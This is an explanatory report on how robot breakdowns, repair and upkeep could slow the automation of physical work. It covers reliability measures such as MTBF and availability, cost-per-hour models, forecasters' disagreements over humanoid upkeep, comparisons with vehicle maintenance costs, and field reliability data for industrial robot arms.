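# How far maintenance and repair slow the automation of physical work

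## How breakdowns and upkeep limit what a robot can do

Automating physical work means having machines do jobs that people do with their bodies, such as lifting boxes, assembling parts or cleaning rooms. Robot arms have done some of these jobs in factories for decades, usually from a fixed spot and with one job each. Engineers are now also building general-purpose robots, which are meant to do many human jobs with the same body. Some are humanoids with two arms and two legs, and others are arms on a wheeled base.

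All of these robots need upkeep, which includes maintenance, repair and spare parts. An employer who replaces a worker with a robot pays for that upkeep and gets no work from the robot while it is broken. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute NIST, traces the concepts for thinking about breakdowns and upkeep to nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives.

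*Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for designing humanoid robots, lists risks such as worn joints, fatigued cables, degraded seals, and people leaning on the robot or grabbing it for support. It treats falling as the defining risk. The cables are one reason the body is hard to maintain. *An Engineer's Guide to Robots* (Rezika, 2026), written for maintenance engineers, notes that hundreds of power, data and sensor conductors must run through rotating joints and survive constant bending. Industrial arms have the same problem, but in a humanoid almost every major joint moves all the time.

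### How often robots fail, and for how long

Mean time between failures (MTBF) is a group of machines' total operating hours, excluding time under repair, divided by their total number of failures. If 100 robots work 1,000 hours each and fail 200 times in total, the MTBF is 500 hours.

A robot's mean time between failures (MTBF) is not its expected lifetime. Suppose 1,000 new robots work 100 hours each and two of them fail. The MTBF is 50,000 hours, nearly six years of non-stop work, but no robot has worked longer than 100 hours, so the test would not reveal a gear that always wears through at 3,000 hours. Texas Instruments' *Reliability terminology*, a chip maker's glossary, defines lifetime separately, as the time until wear-out begins. An MTBF based on two failures is also imprecise, because precision depends on how many failures engineers have seen. According to NIST's handbook, a test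 in which 5 of 10 units fail is more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. The handbook also leaves the engineer and the customer to decide what counts as a failure, so two MTBF figures may not be comparable.

Mean downtime matters too. It is the average number of hours from a failure until the machine works again, including the wait for a technician and parts. Engineers often quote a narrower figure that covers only the repair itself. Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, calls the narrower figure time to repair and the full one time to restore, and for robots the gap between them can be large. In *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026), a robotics researcher recalls that hardware breakdowns, limited spare parts and long repair cycles often shaped experiments. After fitting a new part, a technician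 also has to recalibrate and test the robot before it goes back to work. In Rezika's example, a shoulder motor that sits a fraction of a degree out of place can turn freely and pass its electrical tests but still leave the hand several centimetres from its target. Liu and colleagues recommend hands and sensor heads that users can swap on site, which saves shipping the whole robot away for a minor repair.

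Availability combines the two quantities. It is the share of scheduled time in which the machine can work:

availability = MTBF ÷ (MTBF + mean downtime)

If a robot runs for an average of 500 hours between failures (its MTBF) and each failure stops it for an average of 24 hours, it is available 500 ÷ 524 of the time, or about 95%. The table shows availability for other values of MTBF and downtime.

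| MTBF (hours) | Mean downtime (hours) | Availability | Failures per 10,000 working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 99.2% | 20 |
| 500 | 24 | 95.4% | 20 |
| 500 | 168 | 74.9% | 20 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 95.4% | 200 |
| 2,000 | 96 | 95.4% | 5 |

The first three rows describe the same robot. In the first, a technician is on site with the part on hand, and in the third, the part takes a week to arrive. The last two rows have the same availability as the second. Quanterion (2023), a reliability consultancy, also notes that different pairs of MTBF and repair time can give the same availability. Owning the machines in the last two rows would still be very different, because one needs forty times as many repairs as the other.

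Published availability figures need careful reading because "availability" has several meanings. Adams's NASA note *Availability* separates inherent availability, which counts only repair time, from operational availability, which also counts planned maintenance and delays for parts and paperwork. Inherent availability is easier to calculate and always higher. Planned maintenance can reduce availability more than breakdowns do. Weidman's machines, which coated silicon wafers with metal, were typically available 90% of the time, and planned maintenance took up about 7%.

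Availability also depends on the robot's working pattern. NDIA, a US defence-industry association, cautions in a briefing that people often use availability equations interchangeably, although some apply only to particular patterns of use. The calculation above assumes a robot on duty around the clock. If it works one eight-hour shift a day, a 24-hour outage takes up only eight scheduled hours, and availability rises to about 98%.

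### Early faults, random failures and wear-out

In a large group of machines, the failure rate is usually high when the machines are new, low and steady in the middle of their lives, and high again when they are old. Plotted against age, the rate forms a curve shaped like a bathtub.

GlobalSpec's *Reliability Engineering Handbook, Volume 1* attributes a machine's early faults to poor manufacture, workmanship and quality control. NIST says this early phase typically lasts from several weeks to a few months. The failure rate then levels off, and the remaining failures are random, caused by an unusually heavy load or an unusually weak part and having little to do with age. Most systems spend most of their lives in this phase. Finally, materials wear out and the failure rate climbs. The same pattern holds for machines that technicians repair and return to service.

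In the flat phase, the chance that a machine works for *t* hours without failing is e^(−t/MTBF). A robot with an MTBF of 500 hours has a 92% chance of getting through a 40-hour week and a 37% chance of reaching 500 hours. These odds don't depend on the robot's age, so replacing working parts because they are old doesn't reduce failures in this phase.

Thomas (2018), in *The Costs and Benefits of Advanced Maintenance in Manufacturing*, sorts maintenance into kinds that map onto the curve fairly well. Corrective maintenance (Thomas calls it reactive) happens after a machine has failed or stopped. Preventive maintenance follows a schedule, such as a new gearbox after a set number of hours. It helps against wear-out, but in the random phase a new part is as likely to fail tomorrow as the old one was, and it may introduce early faults. Thomas cites an estimate that manufacturers apply preventive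 maintenance unnecessarily up to half of the time. Condition-based, or predictive, maintenance is meant to avoid this waste by using sensors to track temperature, noise or vibration, so that technicians act when the readings point to a coming failure. It works only when a fault gives some warning, which a slowly fraying cable may do but a fall will not.

An owner can keep a worn robot running by replacing its gears, cables and batteries, so useful life here means the number of working hours after which replacing the robot is cheaper than repairing it. Useful life therefore depends partly on prices. If new robots become much cheaper while repair labour does not, useful life gets shorter even though the hardware is no worse.

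The bathtub curve describes how the failure rate of machines changes as they age. Reliability growth is the rise in MTBF that comes from improving the design, as its makers gather operating hours, find faults and fix them. The two are easy to confuse in a young fleet, where failures may fall over the first few months only because the weak units have already broken.

### Why a machine with many joints fails often

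A robot made of reliable parts can still break down often if it has many of them. For example, a robot might have 30 joints, each with a mean time between failures of 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years of continuous running. If any one joint failure stops the robot, the joints form what engineers call a series system. If the failures are also random and independent, their rates add up. Each joint fails at a rate of 1/40,000 per hour, so the robot fails at a rate of 30/40,000 per hour. That is one failure every 1,333 hours on average, or about eight weeks of continuous running.

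A single joint has a 97.5% chance of lasting 1,000 hours, but the chance that all 30 joints last that long is only 47%. For the robot to reach a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 10,000 hours, each joint would need an MTBF of 300,000 hours. Adding two dexterous hands with 20 joints each, of the same quality, would reduce the robot's MTBF to about 570 hours. Failures of batteries, computers and cameras would lower it further.

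The assumptions are rough, and they err in both directions. Some failures will not stop a robot, since one with a dead finger can perhaps still push a trolley. But failures are not always independent. If a knee gives way, the robot can fall and break a wrist and a camera. For this reason, Liu and colleagues want robots to tuck and roll when they detect a loss of balance, and to have brakes that prevent a collapse when the power fails.

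The standard remedy is redundancy, which keeps a system working as long as one of several parallel parts works. If two parallel joints each have a 2.5% chance of failing within 1,000 hours, the chance that both fail in that time is only about 0.06%. But a humanoid has no room for a spare knee, so keeping spare robots is more practical. A site that needs 20 robots, each available 95.4% of the time, will have all 20 working only 39% of the time. If it owns 22, at least 20 will be working 92% of the time, provided that failures are independent and no robot has to wait for repair to begin.

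### A broken robot and a stuck robot

When a robot stops, it has often dropped a box, lost track of an object or wedged its hand in a shelf, and a person has to reset, free or correct it. These events are called interventions, to distinguish them from hardware failures, which need repair.

The semiconductor industry has drawn this line for years in E10, a standard from its trade association SEMI for measuring equipment reliability. In the version that Weidman taught in 2009, an "assist" is an unplanned stop that ends when an operator or host computer restarts the machine, with no parts replaced except specified consumables. Any other unplanned stop is a failure. Since every interruption is one or the other, the rates add:

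1 ÷ (time between interruptions) = 1 ÷ (time between assists) + 1 ÷ MTBF

Current general-purpose robots can need human help far more often than their hardware fails. In *Habilis-β*, Tommoro Robotics (2026) ran a humanoid on a logistics task for an hour at a time and counted an intervention whenever the robot exceeded a time limit or an operator had to abort the run. The robot completed 124 tasks an hour and needed help every 137 seconds on average. If its hardware failed every 500 hours on average (an invented figure), it would need help about 13,000 times for each hardware failure. Nobody could judge its hardware from the interruption rate. Its 95% availability would not make it productive either. If each intervention took a person 30 seconds, one robot would use about 13 minutes of human time every hour.

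The remedies also differ, because better software can reduce how often a robot needs help but can't repair a stripped gear. On the same task, an older control model, π0.5, needed help every 46 seconds, so better software alone roughly tripled the time between interventions.

Still, the boundary is less clear in practice than in the definitions. In *System Design for Maintaining Internal State Consistency in Long-Horizon Robotic Tabletop Games* (2026), a study of a game-playing robot, 9 recorded failures came from perception or reasoning and 11 from unstable hardware, such as a gripper that closed inconsistently. Minor hardware errors became more frequent after about five and a half hours of continuous running. Twenty failures on one robot is a tiny sample, but the pattern is plausible. An operator who saw only dropped pieces would log them all as interventions. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Physical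 AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that engineers who retrain the software after every error may teach it to compensate for a deteriorating machine that needs repair.

### Four routes from upkeep to slower automation

Upkeep could slow the replacement of human workers by making each hour of robot work more expensive, reducing the hours a robot works, tying up scarce technicians, or diverting output to replacing worn-out machines.

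Cost and lost hours come together in a single figure, the cost per productive hour. This is all the yearly costs of a robot divided by the hours of human-equivalent work it delivers:

C = (K + U + E + S) ÷ (H × A × v)

- C is the cost per productive hour.
- K is the yearly capital cost, roughly the purchase price divided by the years of useful life, plus any interest.
- U is the yearly cost of upkeep.
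- E is the yearly cost of energy.
- S is the yearly cost of supervision, including the people who carry out interventions.
- H is the number of hours per year for which the owner schedules the robot.
- A is availability.
- v is the robot's speed relative to a human, so that 0.5 means half as much finished work per hour.

In an invented example, a robot costs $80,000 and lasts four years, so K is $20,000 a year. Upkeep costs $5,000 a year, energy $1,000 and supervision $4,000. The owner schedules the robot for 5,000 hours a year, and it works at 60% of human speed. At 95.4% availability, an hour of human-equivalent work costs about $10.50. If parts take a week to arrive and availability falls to 75%, the cost rises to about $13.40, with no change in the repair bill. If instead the robot lasts only two years, K doubles and the cost is about $17.50. Unreliable hardware can therefore raise the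 hourly cost through upkeep (U), availability (A) and the yearly cost of the robot itself (K), and the repair bill shows only the first.

The speed term can be misleading unless it counts only finished, usable work and includes the time a robot waits for a person to free it. *Physical AI* has a similar formula that avoids this problem by dividing total cost, including the cost of ruined material, by the number of valid outputs. That formula suits a laboratory robot that fills vials, but hours are more convenient for comparing a robot with a worker across many jobs.

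The demand for technicians depends on how many hours of maintenance labour a robot needs for each hour it works. This differs from downtime, since a robot may wait two days for a repair that takes one person an afternoon. If the ratio is 0.01, then 100 robots that each work 5,000 hours a year need a total of 5,000 hours of maintenance labour a year, or about three full-time technicians. U already includes their wages. But if there is nobody to hire, money does not help immediately, so robots wait longer for repair and availability falls. A shortage could therefore hold back automation even where the estimated cost per productive hour is attractive.

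The output diverted to replacing worn-out robots matters most when robots become numerous. Depreciation is the share of a stock of machines that wears out or is retired each year. A robot with a useful life of 20,000 working hours that works about 5,000 hours a year lasts about four years, so depreciation is roughly a quarter. The owners of 1,000 robots must then buy about 250 new ones a year to keep the same number, and only production beyond that adds to the robot workforce. For robots that help to build other robots, useful life matters relative to payback time, which is the time a robot needs to produce value equal to its own cost. A robot that pays for itself in one year and lasts four leaves three years of surplus for expansion. If robots wear out before they have paid for themselves, a robot industry that depends on its own output will shrink.

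## Three views of how much upkeep matters

Forecasters who have considered robot breakdowns disagree about how much they matter. Some expect robots to become so cheap relative to the wages they replace that owners can afford almost any repair bill or buy another robot. Others think repair is expensive and will remain so after robots become cheap. A third group expects upkeep to limit the use of robots for years, until engineers make them durable and easy to fix.

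### Robots cheap enough to throw away

The case for ignoring upkeep depends on robots becoming cheap. Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough estimates from January 2025, starts with a humanoid that costs about $100,000 and production of perhaps 10,000 a year. Todd assumes that costs will fall by about 20% with every doubling of production, as they did in solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $10,000. Todd thinks another tenfold fall, to $1,000, is plausible because a humanoid contains only about a tenth of the material in a car. He then doubles that figure to $2,000 because the parts for fine movement may stay hard to make.

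A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years provides about 26,000 hours of work, so the hardware costs roughly 40 cents an hour. Todd adds nearly 40 cents an hour for maintenance, assuming it costs a third of the purchase price each year, and about 3 cents for electricity. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects better algorithms to make that negligible within six years. His total is under $1 an hour, and plausibly under 20 cents with the cheaper robot. He is describing robots that can truly substitute for people, which in the cost formula above means setting availability and relative speed to 1 and supervision to zero.

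Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gets a similar result from a higher price in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He reasons that a humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars at car-industry volumes. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for around $13,500. If a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of one person who costs $30 an hour, it repays its price in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working day and night.

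Binder's calculation leaves out upkeep, but including it changes little. At Todd's rate of a third of the price each year, upkeep on a $30,000 robot costs about $1.10 an hour, which lengthens the payback time by less than two days. The robot's speed and hours matter far more. It takes twelve weeks to pay for itself if it works at half human speed, or 25 weeks if it works only 40 hours a week.

With a margin that wide, an owner might skip repairs entirely. Neither Todd nor Binder proposes this, but a commenter on the online forum LessWrong comes close. In a comment on *How quickly could robots scale up?*, the reader suggests that the first humanoids able to replace factory and construction workers "might wear out after a year" and still be good enough.

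If an owner scraps each robot at its first hardware failure, the average hardware cost per working hour is the purchase price divided by the mean time between failures (MTBF). The table shows this cost.

| Purchase price | MTBF of 500 hours | MTBF of 2,000 hours | MTBF of 8,760 hours (one year non-stop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $4.00 | $1.00 | $0.23 |
| $10,000 | $20.00 | $5.00 | $1.14 |
| $30,000 | $60.00 | $15.00 | $3.42 |
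| $100,000 | $200.00 | $50.00 | $11.42 |

Scrapping a robot every time one breaks is affordable against a $30 hourly wage in most of the table. The exceptions are expensive robots that break often. A $30,000 robot with an MTBF of 500 hours would cost twice as much as the worker. Owners would spend less than these figures because they would repair any fault that costs less to fix than the robot is worth. The table therefore shows the most that breakdowns can add to the hardware cost, as long as a replacement is always at hand.

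For now, precision gearboxes are scarce enough that a humanoid robot with a dead camera and 30 good gearboxes would often be worth repairing, or at least stripping for parts. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that the world's supply of these gearboxes would allow about 500,000 a year if humanoid makers took all of it. That output could sustain a workforce of 1.5 million if each robot lasted three years, but only 125,000 if owners scrapped their robots after three months. Denain and Rivière think gearbox output could grow 10- to 30-fold by 2030 if demand surged, so the shortage may pass.

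### The million-mile car

The opposing view comes from people who have watched industrial machines at work. Another reader in the comments under *How quickly could robots scale up?* objected that Todd had left out the cost of service. This reader said that on their flights to Monterrey, a manufacturing city in northern Mexico, about 80% of the passengers looked like technicians in their thirties or forties. Many wore polo shirts with equipment makers' logos, and they were on their way to service machines in the new, highly automated plants on the city's eastern side.

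The reader then asked what would happen when a robot's motor or touch sensor failed. Two technicians would probably fly in, maybe from overseas, and somebody would have to pay for their flights, their salaries, and three days of hotels and meals. If such a visit cost $6,000 (an invented figure), it would equal a fifth of the price of Binder's robot and three times the price of Todd's cheapest one. Nobody would call the technicians for a robot as cheap as Todd's, as the scrapping argument also holds.

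The reader granted that the problem would shrink once a standard design became common, but pointed out that even routine car maintenance can cost hundreds of dollars. The reader expected AI to become good enough fairly soon at the diagnosis and repair needed for robots to fix each other, but expected sensors and moving parts to improve more slowly. Over the next few decades, the reader forecast huge advances in automation, along with huge hiring of people to keep the robots running.

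Todd replied that he had assumed robots would last only three years on average, and figured that they would not need much maintenance to last that long. Any further repairs worth doing would extend a robot's life and could make the hardware cheaper per year than he had estimated. He was also picturing a world after a big increase in production, with robot repair shops as common as garages, so nobody would need to fly in specialists. As a comparison, he guessed that a car's yearly maintenance costs under 10% of its purchase price.

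Todd makes a good point about longer life. Repair is optional, and owners pay for it because the alternative costs more. But the argument depends on the robot lasting three years without much help, and three years is a very long time for a machine to work non-stop. The reader's answer addressed this problem.

An average American drives about 45,000 miles in three years. A car that ran 20 hours a day, like Todd's robot, would cover about a million, or 22 times as far. The reader guessed that it would go through two engines and three transmissions, if anyone could keep it running that long. It would need 22 times the maintenance, which would raise Todd's 10% to 220% of the purchase price. The reader also compared the robot to an office copier. A very good copier costs about $10,000 and, like the robot, contains motors, cameras and computers, but it would soon need frequent repairs if it ran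 day and night.

Todd found this helpful and conceded that his full hardware costs could be off by a factor of two. He often revises his articles, and his current text includes a maintenance allowance that roughly doubles the hardware cost, which matches the concession.

This concession is too small, given the reader's arithmetic. Todd's 10% was a yearly rate, so the 220% must be yearly too. A $10,000 robot that wears out in three years and needs $22,000 of upkeep every year would cost about $2.90 per hour of non-stop work, more than seven times Todd's figure for hardware alone. But $2.90 is less than a tenth of a $30 hourly wage. Binder's payback time would lengthen from six weeks to eight.

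But if robots still cost $100,000, the same percentages give a cost of about $29 an hour, and the robot saves almost nothing. The view that upkeep barely matters therefore depends on both robots and repairs becoming cheap. Mass production may well make spare parts cheaper, but it has no obvious effect on the price of a technician's time. If the price of a robot falls from $10,000 to $2,000 and its upkeep stays at $3,300 a year, the hourly cost falls only to about 49 cents, well above the 20 cents that Todd thinks plausible.

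### What hard-worked vehicles cost to maintain

We can check the reader's 220% against good data on what cars cost to maintain. Bradley and Myhre-Nunes, in *What Is the Total Cost of Owning a Car?*, report 2026 figures from AAA, the American motoring association. Maintenance, repairs and tyres average 11.7 cents a mile, or about $1,755 for a year of 15,000 miles. The Greenwich Free Press's *AAA*, a news report on the same study, gives the average price of a new car as $39,376, so yearly upkeep is about 4.5% of the price. With the higher average of $49,855 from Kelley Blue Book's *New-Vehicle Prices Trend Higher in July* (2026), it is about 3.5%. Todd's guess of under 10% was right, and the reader's starting figure was at least double the real one.

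AAA's figures stop at five years and 75,000 miles, before most cars need a repair as big as a new engine. Cars driven for a living are a better test. For *Revised Expense Model*, a report to New York's taxi regulator, Parrott (2024) surveyed Uber and Lyft drivers about their expenses and received at least 3,000 substantially complete responses. The follow-up, *CNYCA Supplemental Expense Report* (Parrott, 2025), puts maintenance at $4,500 a year for a full-time driver who owns a petrol or hybrid car. At 32,500 miles a year, that is 13.8 cents a mile, only a quarter more than the 11.04 cents that AAA's *Your Driving Costs* (2025) gives for ordinary drivers.

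These cars can also last a long time. In a sample of common models from 2015 to 2019 that were still in service, the average odometer reading was nearly 197,000 miles, and the typical 2015 Prius v had passed 300,000. The sample left out cars that had already failed, so it gives little evidence of how many fail early. The cost figures also call for some caution, because the regulator's previous model, from 2019, allowed only 4.7 cents a mile for maintenance, about a third of what the drivers later reported.

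The table applies these rates to different amounts of driving, with a car price of $39,376 in every row. The taxi mileage comes from an older City of New York fact sheet. The last two rows extend the ride-hailing rate well beyond the distances drivers reported.

| Use | Miles a year | Upkeep per mile | Yearly upkeep as a share of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | 15,000 | 11.7¢ | 4.5% |
| New York ride-hailing car | 32,500 | 13.8¢ | 11% |
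| New York yellow taxi | 70,000 | 13.8¢ | 25% |
| 20 hours a day at 15 mph | 109,500 | 13.8¢ | 38% |
| 20 hours a day at 46 mph | 333,000 | 13.8¢ | 117% |

The last row shows the reader's million-mile car, with upkeep at about half the reader's figure. To reach a million miles in three years, the car has to average 46 miles an hour for 20 hours a day. A typical New York ride-hailing trip covers 7.5 miles in half an hour, or 15 miles an hour. At that speed, a car driven 20 hours a day would cost 38% of its price a year to maintain, close to the third that Todd allows for a robot. The match is partly luck, because there is no reason an hour of robot work should be equivalent to 15 miles of driving.

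Comparing upkeep with yearly capital costs avoids having to convert robot hours into miles. Parrott's drivers pay 13.8 cents a mile for maintenance and 27.3 cents for the car itself. According to Murray (2025), American trucking companies in 2023 paid 20.2 cents a mile for repair and maintenance and 36 cents in truck and trailer payments. In both cases, upkeep costs about half as much as the machine. Todd's allowance makes the two equal, so by this test he is more cautious than the vehicle data require. The reader's 220% makes upkeep more than six times the yearly cost of the machine, and few owners would put up with that for long. They would sell earlier or buy a different model, which is partly why the ratio among real vehicles is low.

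Upkeep per hour supports Todd's view less well. At 15 miles an hour, a New York ride-hailing car costs about $2.10 an hour to maintain. Trucks cost more. ATRI's *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), from the American trucking industry's research institute, equates 16.1 cents a mile with $7.33 an hour, which implies a speed of about 46 miles an hour. At that speed, Murray's repair figure comes to roughly $9 an hour. If a robot needed as much maintenance per hour as the ride-hailing car, maintenance alone would cost more than twice Todd's $1 total. The robot would still be cheap compared with a worker who earns $30 an hour, but not compared with one who earns $3. The lower wage matters because Todd's expected demand for a billion robots a year is based on physical workers all over the world.

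The trucking data also give some support to the idea that upkeep costs persist. Trucks are a mature product with a dense network of mechanics, but their repair costs per mile have risen 45% since 2019, against general inflation of 26%, according to Fleet Maintenance's *M&R cost per mile rose nearly 9% in 2025*. Breakdowns also became more frequent in 2025. Upkeep does not necessarily get cheaper as an industry grows and gains experience, though a young technology may do better, since its designers still have easy faults to fix.

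The comparison with vehicles is imperfect, and the differences could make a humanoid's upkeep either higher or lower than a car's. AAA looks at top-selling models, which benefit from more than a century of car-making, while humanoids are new and will probably fail more often. A humanoid also has far more powered joints than a car, so it has more places to fail. It has no combustion engine to replace, but most of a car's upkeep has little to do with the engine. In AAA's 2026 figures, electric cars cost between 2% and 28% less to maintain than petrol cars of the same type.

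A reader of the Substack version of Todd's estimate argued that cars are the wrong comparison because they are simple to assemble and forgiving of small errors. The reader thought humanoids are more like surgical robots or the chambers in which manufacturers make computer chips, which cost millions of dollars and need careful calibration one at a time. If the reader is right, a repair shop for humanoids will need better equipment and more skilled staff than a garage, and Todd's price of $10,000 would also be in doubt.

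A breakdown costs the owner lost work as well as the repair bill. A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does about $5,000 worth of work in a week, so a week's wait for a part costs half the price of a $10,000 robot. Owners can keep a few spares at that price, but spares are much harder to justify at $100,000 each.

### Waiting for robots that are easy to repair

Upkeep could take a long time to become affordable, even if it eventually does. The consulting firm McKinsey holds roughly this view. Its *Humanoid robots* names four conditions that humanoids must meet before companies deploy them at scale: they must be safe to use without fences, keep working through a shift, move and handle objects better, and become much cheaper. McKinsey thinks full-scale deployment is years away but does not doubt that it can happen.

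McKinsey calls the second condition "sustained uptime" and ranks it just behind safety because it does the most to determine whether a robot earns back its cost. The problem is mainly battery life, since most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge and real shifts last eight to twelve. Running out of charge is a different problem from the breakdowns in the availability formula, and it has simpler remedies. Workers could swap battery packs in minutes, or robots could charge quickly during breaks. McKinsey mentions recovery from stumbles and minor faults as a secondary way to improve uptime.

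Batteries do add to upkeep, though, because they wear out with use. A robot that works around the clock and runs for three hours per charge goes through about 2,900 charges a year. McKinsey notes that safer battery chemistries last longer but hold less energy. An owner who swaps packs to keep a robot running will regularly have to buy new ones.

McKinsey recommends designing humanoids with joints or whole limbs that a technician can swap quickly, which would lower the cost of ownership even before robots get cheaper. Quick repair matters most at today's prices. McKinsey puts the cost of current prototypes at $150,000 to $500,000. By Binder's method, such a robot would have to work non-stop for 30 to 99 weeks to pay for itself, or two and a half to eight years at 40 hours a week. At that pace, it could easily wear out before then. McKinsey thinks the price has to fall to between $20,000 and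 $50,000, which would cut the payback time to four to ten weeks of non-stop work.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could maintain and expand themselves without human labour. Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has a median estimate of 50 years. He thinks that once someone has built a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, it will take another 10 to 20 years to get to 100 million or a billion robots that are cost-effective and easy to repair.

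Lee's main example is Starship, which makes wheeled robots that deliver lunch along pavements at four miles an hour. Lee saw one at a university in Virginia six years before the conversation, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough in hardware. Lee suspects the cause is some mixture of the engineering needed to make them reliable and easy to repair, the human labour of maintaining them, and thin profits. He admits that he can't say exactly why, so the example is better evidence that physical products spread slowly than that upkeep is the reason.

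Cotra replied that robots are held back more by their "brains" than their bodies. She asked why, if everyone agreed that the bodies were good enough and production was doubling every year, they shouldn't extrapolate the trend, as forecasters do with solar panels and batteries. Lee accepted this for manufacturing cost, which tends to fall predictably as production grows, but not for repair. He argued that a robot whose owner has to send it back to the factory after a week because its elbow motor has stopped working will not make economic sense, however many the factory can build. He compared the problem to self-driving cars. Ten years ago, the software of Waymo, a robotaxi company, handled 99% of situations correctly, but it proved very hard to predict how long the rest would take.

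Production figures can't yet settle this. Denain and Rivière find that humanoid output has been doubling about every six months, which looks like the trend Cotra asked for. But they note that most buyers want the robots for research or marketing, since few humanoids can do much useful work. Those buyers, unlike a warehouse, can tolerate a machine that breaks every few days. Until warehouses buy humanoids in large numbers, fast growth in production is weak evidence about repair.

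Some of Lee's 10 to 20 years would pass even if robots never broke. Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If production then doubled every year, the total built would reach 100 million about six to nine years after the surge. On those assumptions, repair and everything else in Lee's estimate would together add 1 to 14 years.

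Lee also thinks the size of the fleet matters. He says that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, they could manage with robots that break once a week, by constantly repairing or replacing them. But he thinks they would need tens of millions. His point seems right, if incomplete, and it limits the scrapping argument, because a laboratory or a single rich company can treat robots as disposable long before a whole economy can.

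In the meantime, Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines that are cheaper, tougher and easier to fix, with a person nearby to carry parts to the robot or repair it when it breaks. Automation might then cover 95% to 99% of a job, and repair would be part of the remainder. Lee would think full automation could come earlier if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even with mediocre hands, or if their cost and ease of repair improved faster than he expects.

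### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to a handful of factual questions:

1. **How reliable are the industrial robots already at work?** They are the most mature robots there are, so they show what decades of engineering can achieve. They may also show how much service the technicians on the Monterrey flights really provide.
2. **How long do general-purpose robots last in real jobs?** Binder's robot must survive 1,000 hours to repay its price. Todd's must survive 26,000. Lee talks about prototypes that need repair after a few days.
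3. **How fast can robot reliability improve?** Cotra would extrapolate from production trends once the bodies are good enough, and Lee thinks durability and ease of repair follow a less predictable path.
4. **Who will do the repairs?** Todd imagines local repair shops, and his critic imagines technicians on aeroplanes. It matters how many hours of their time each robot needs, and whether robots can take over the work.
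5. **Does a robot remain cheaper than a worker after its owner has paid for upkeep, lost time and supervision?** The answer may change as robots get cheaper and technicians don't.
6. **What happens when robots build robots?** Binder calculates that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow the growth of an automated economy. Whether the same is true of robots that wear out quickly is a separate question.
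7. **How many years of delay does all this add up to?** Lee's 10 to 20 years covers manufacturing as well as repair, and he offers it as a judgement rather than a calculation.

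## How reliable installed industrial robots are

Fixed factory arms have the longest service record of any robots. Most work behind a fence and repeat the same movements for years with a welding gun, paint sprayer or gripper. Their record is the best available evidence of how much upkeep a mature robot needs.

### What the makers claim

Robot makers quote a long mean time between failures (MTBF) for their arms. Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, lists claims of 40,000, 60,000, 80,000 and 100,000 hours. According to *The Review of Reliability Factors Related to Industrial Robots* (2020), the average claim is 50,000 to 60,000 hours. Formic, which supplies factories with robots for an hourly fee, tells customers that an arm with an MTBF of 100,000 hours could run for more than 11 years without failing.

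A single robot arm could run for ten years without a failure, but a large group of arms would not. Suppose a carmaker owns 1,000 arms and each works 6,000 hours a year. Together they work 6 million hours, so at a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 100,000 hours they have about 60 failures a year, or more than one a week. At an MTBF of 40,000 hours they have 150. If failures are random, even an arm with the higher MTBF has only a 55% chance of getting through ten years without one.

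At 6,000 hours a year, an arm would take nearly 17 years to work 100,000 hours. The *Review* puts the life of a typical arm at 10 to 15 years, after which worn gears and bearings make it imprecise, although a refurbished arm can work longer. The claimed MTBF can exceed the arm's life because it excludes wear-out.

MTBF also leaves out the maintenance an arm gets between failures. The *Review* recommends checking cables, connectors and oil leaks before each automatic run. Every year, technicians also replace the battery that keeps the arm's position data in memory. They also grease the gears, and they overhaul the whole arm every three to five years.

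A plant with a robot failure every week has good reason to want a warning, especially if one broken arm can stop a production line. It is therefore consistent for the makers of such reliable robots to sell software that predicts breakdowns, though Sickler, who was president of a company that sold robot-monitoring software, finds it odd. ABB's *Boosting Robot Uptime and Efficiency by Preventing Unexpected Failures* advertises a service to find the hardest-worked robots in a factory before their gearboxes break. ABB compares each robot with more than two decades of data from thousands of others. Those data could provide a far better test of the makers' claims than any published study, but the page gives no failure rates.

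### What factories have recorded

The best field result comes from Toyota. The *Review* describes a study of 300 robots on a car assembly line, where the mean time between failures (MTBF) rose to about 30,000 hours. If each robot worked 5,000 hours a year, the line would have had about 50 robot failures a year. The researchers credited much of this result to the people who ran the line, so a factory that takes less care of its robots may not do as well.

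Robots in one car plant's paint shop were less reliable, and their reliability varied more. *Case Study on Reliability of Automotive Painting Shop Robots* (2015) estimated from seven years of maintenance records that the robots' chances of working 10,000 hours without a failure ranged from 15% to 62%. Since the study assumed a constant failure rate, these figures imply a mean time between failures of 5,300 to 21,000 hours.

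Fudzin and Majid (2015), in *Reliability and availability analysis for robot subsystem in automotive assembly plant*, found that even the least available robot could work 99.41% of the time. In a related study, apparently of the same plant, Majid and Fudzin give the lowest mean time between failures as 5,280 hours. If both figures belong to the same robot, each failure stopped it for about 31 hours on average. These long stoppages hardly affected availability because failures were so rare.

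The line as a whole was less reliable than its individual robots. Fudzin and Majid calculated that the least reliable robot had a 38% chance of working 5,000 hours without a failure. A group of robots in series, where any one failure stops the group, had only a 2.8% chance. This implies a stoppage about every 1,400 hours.

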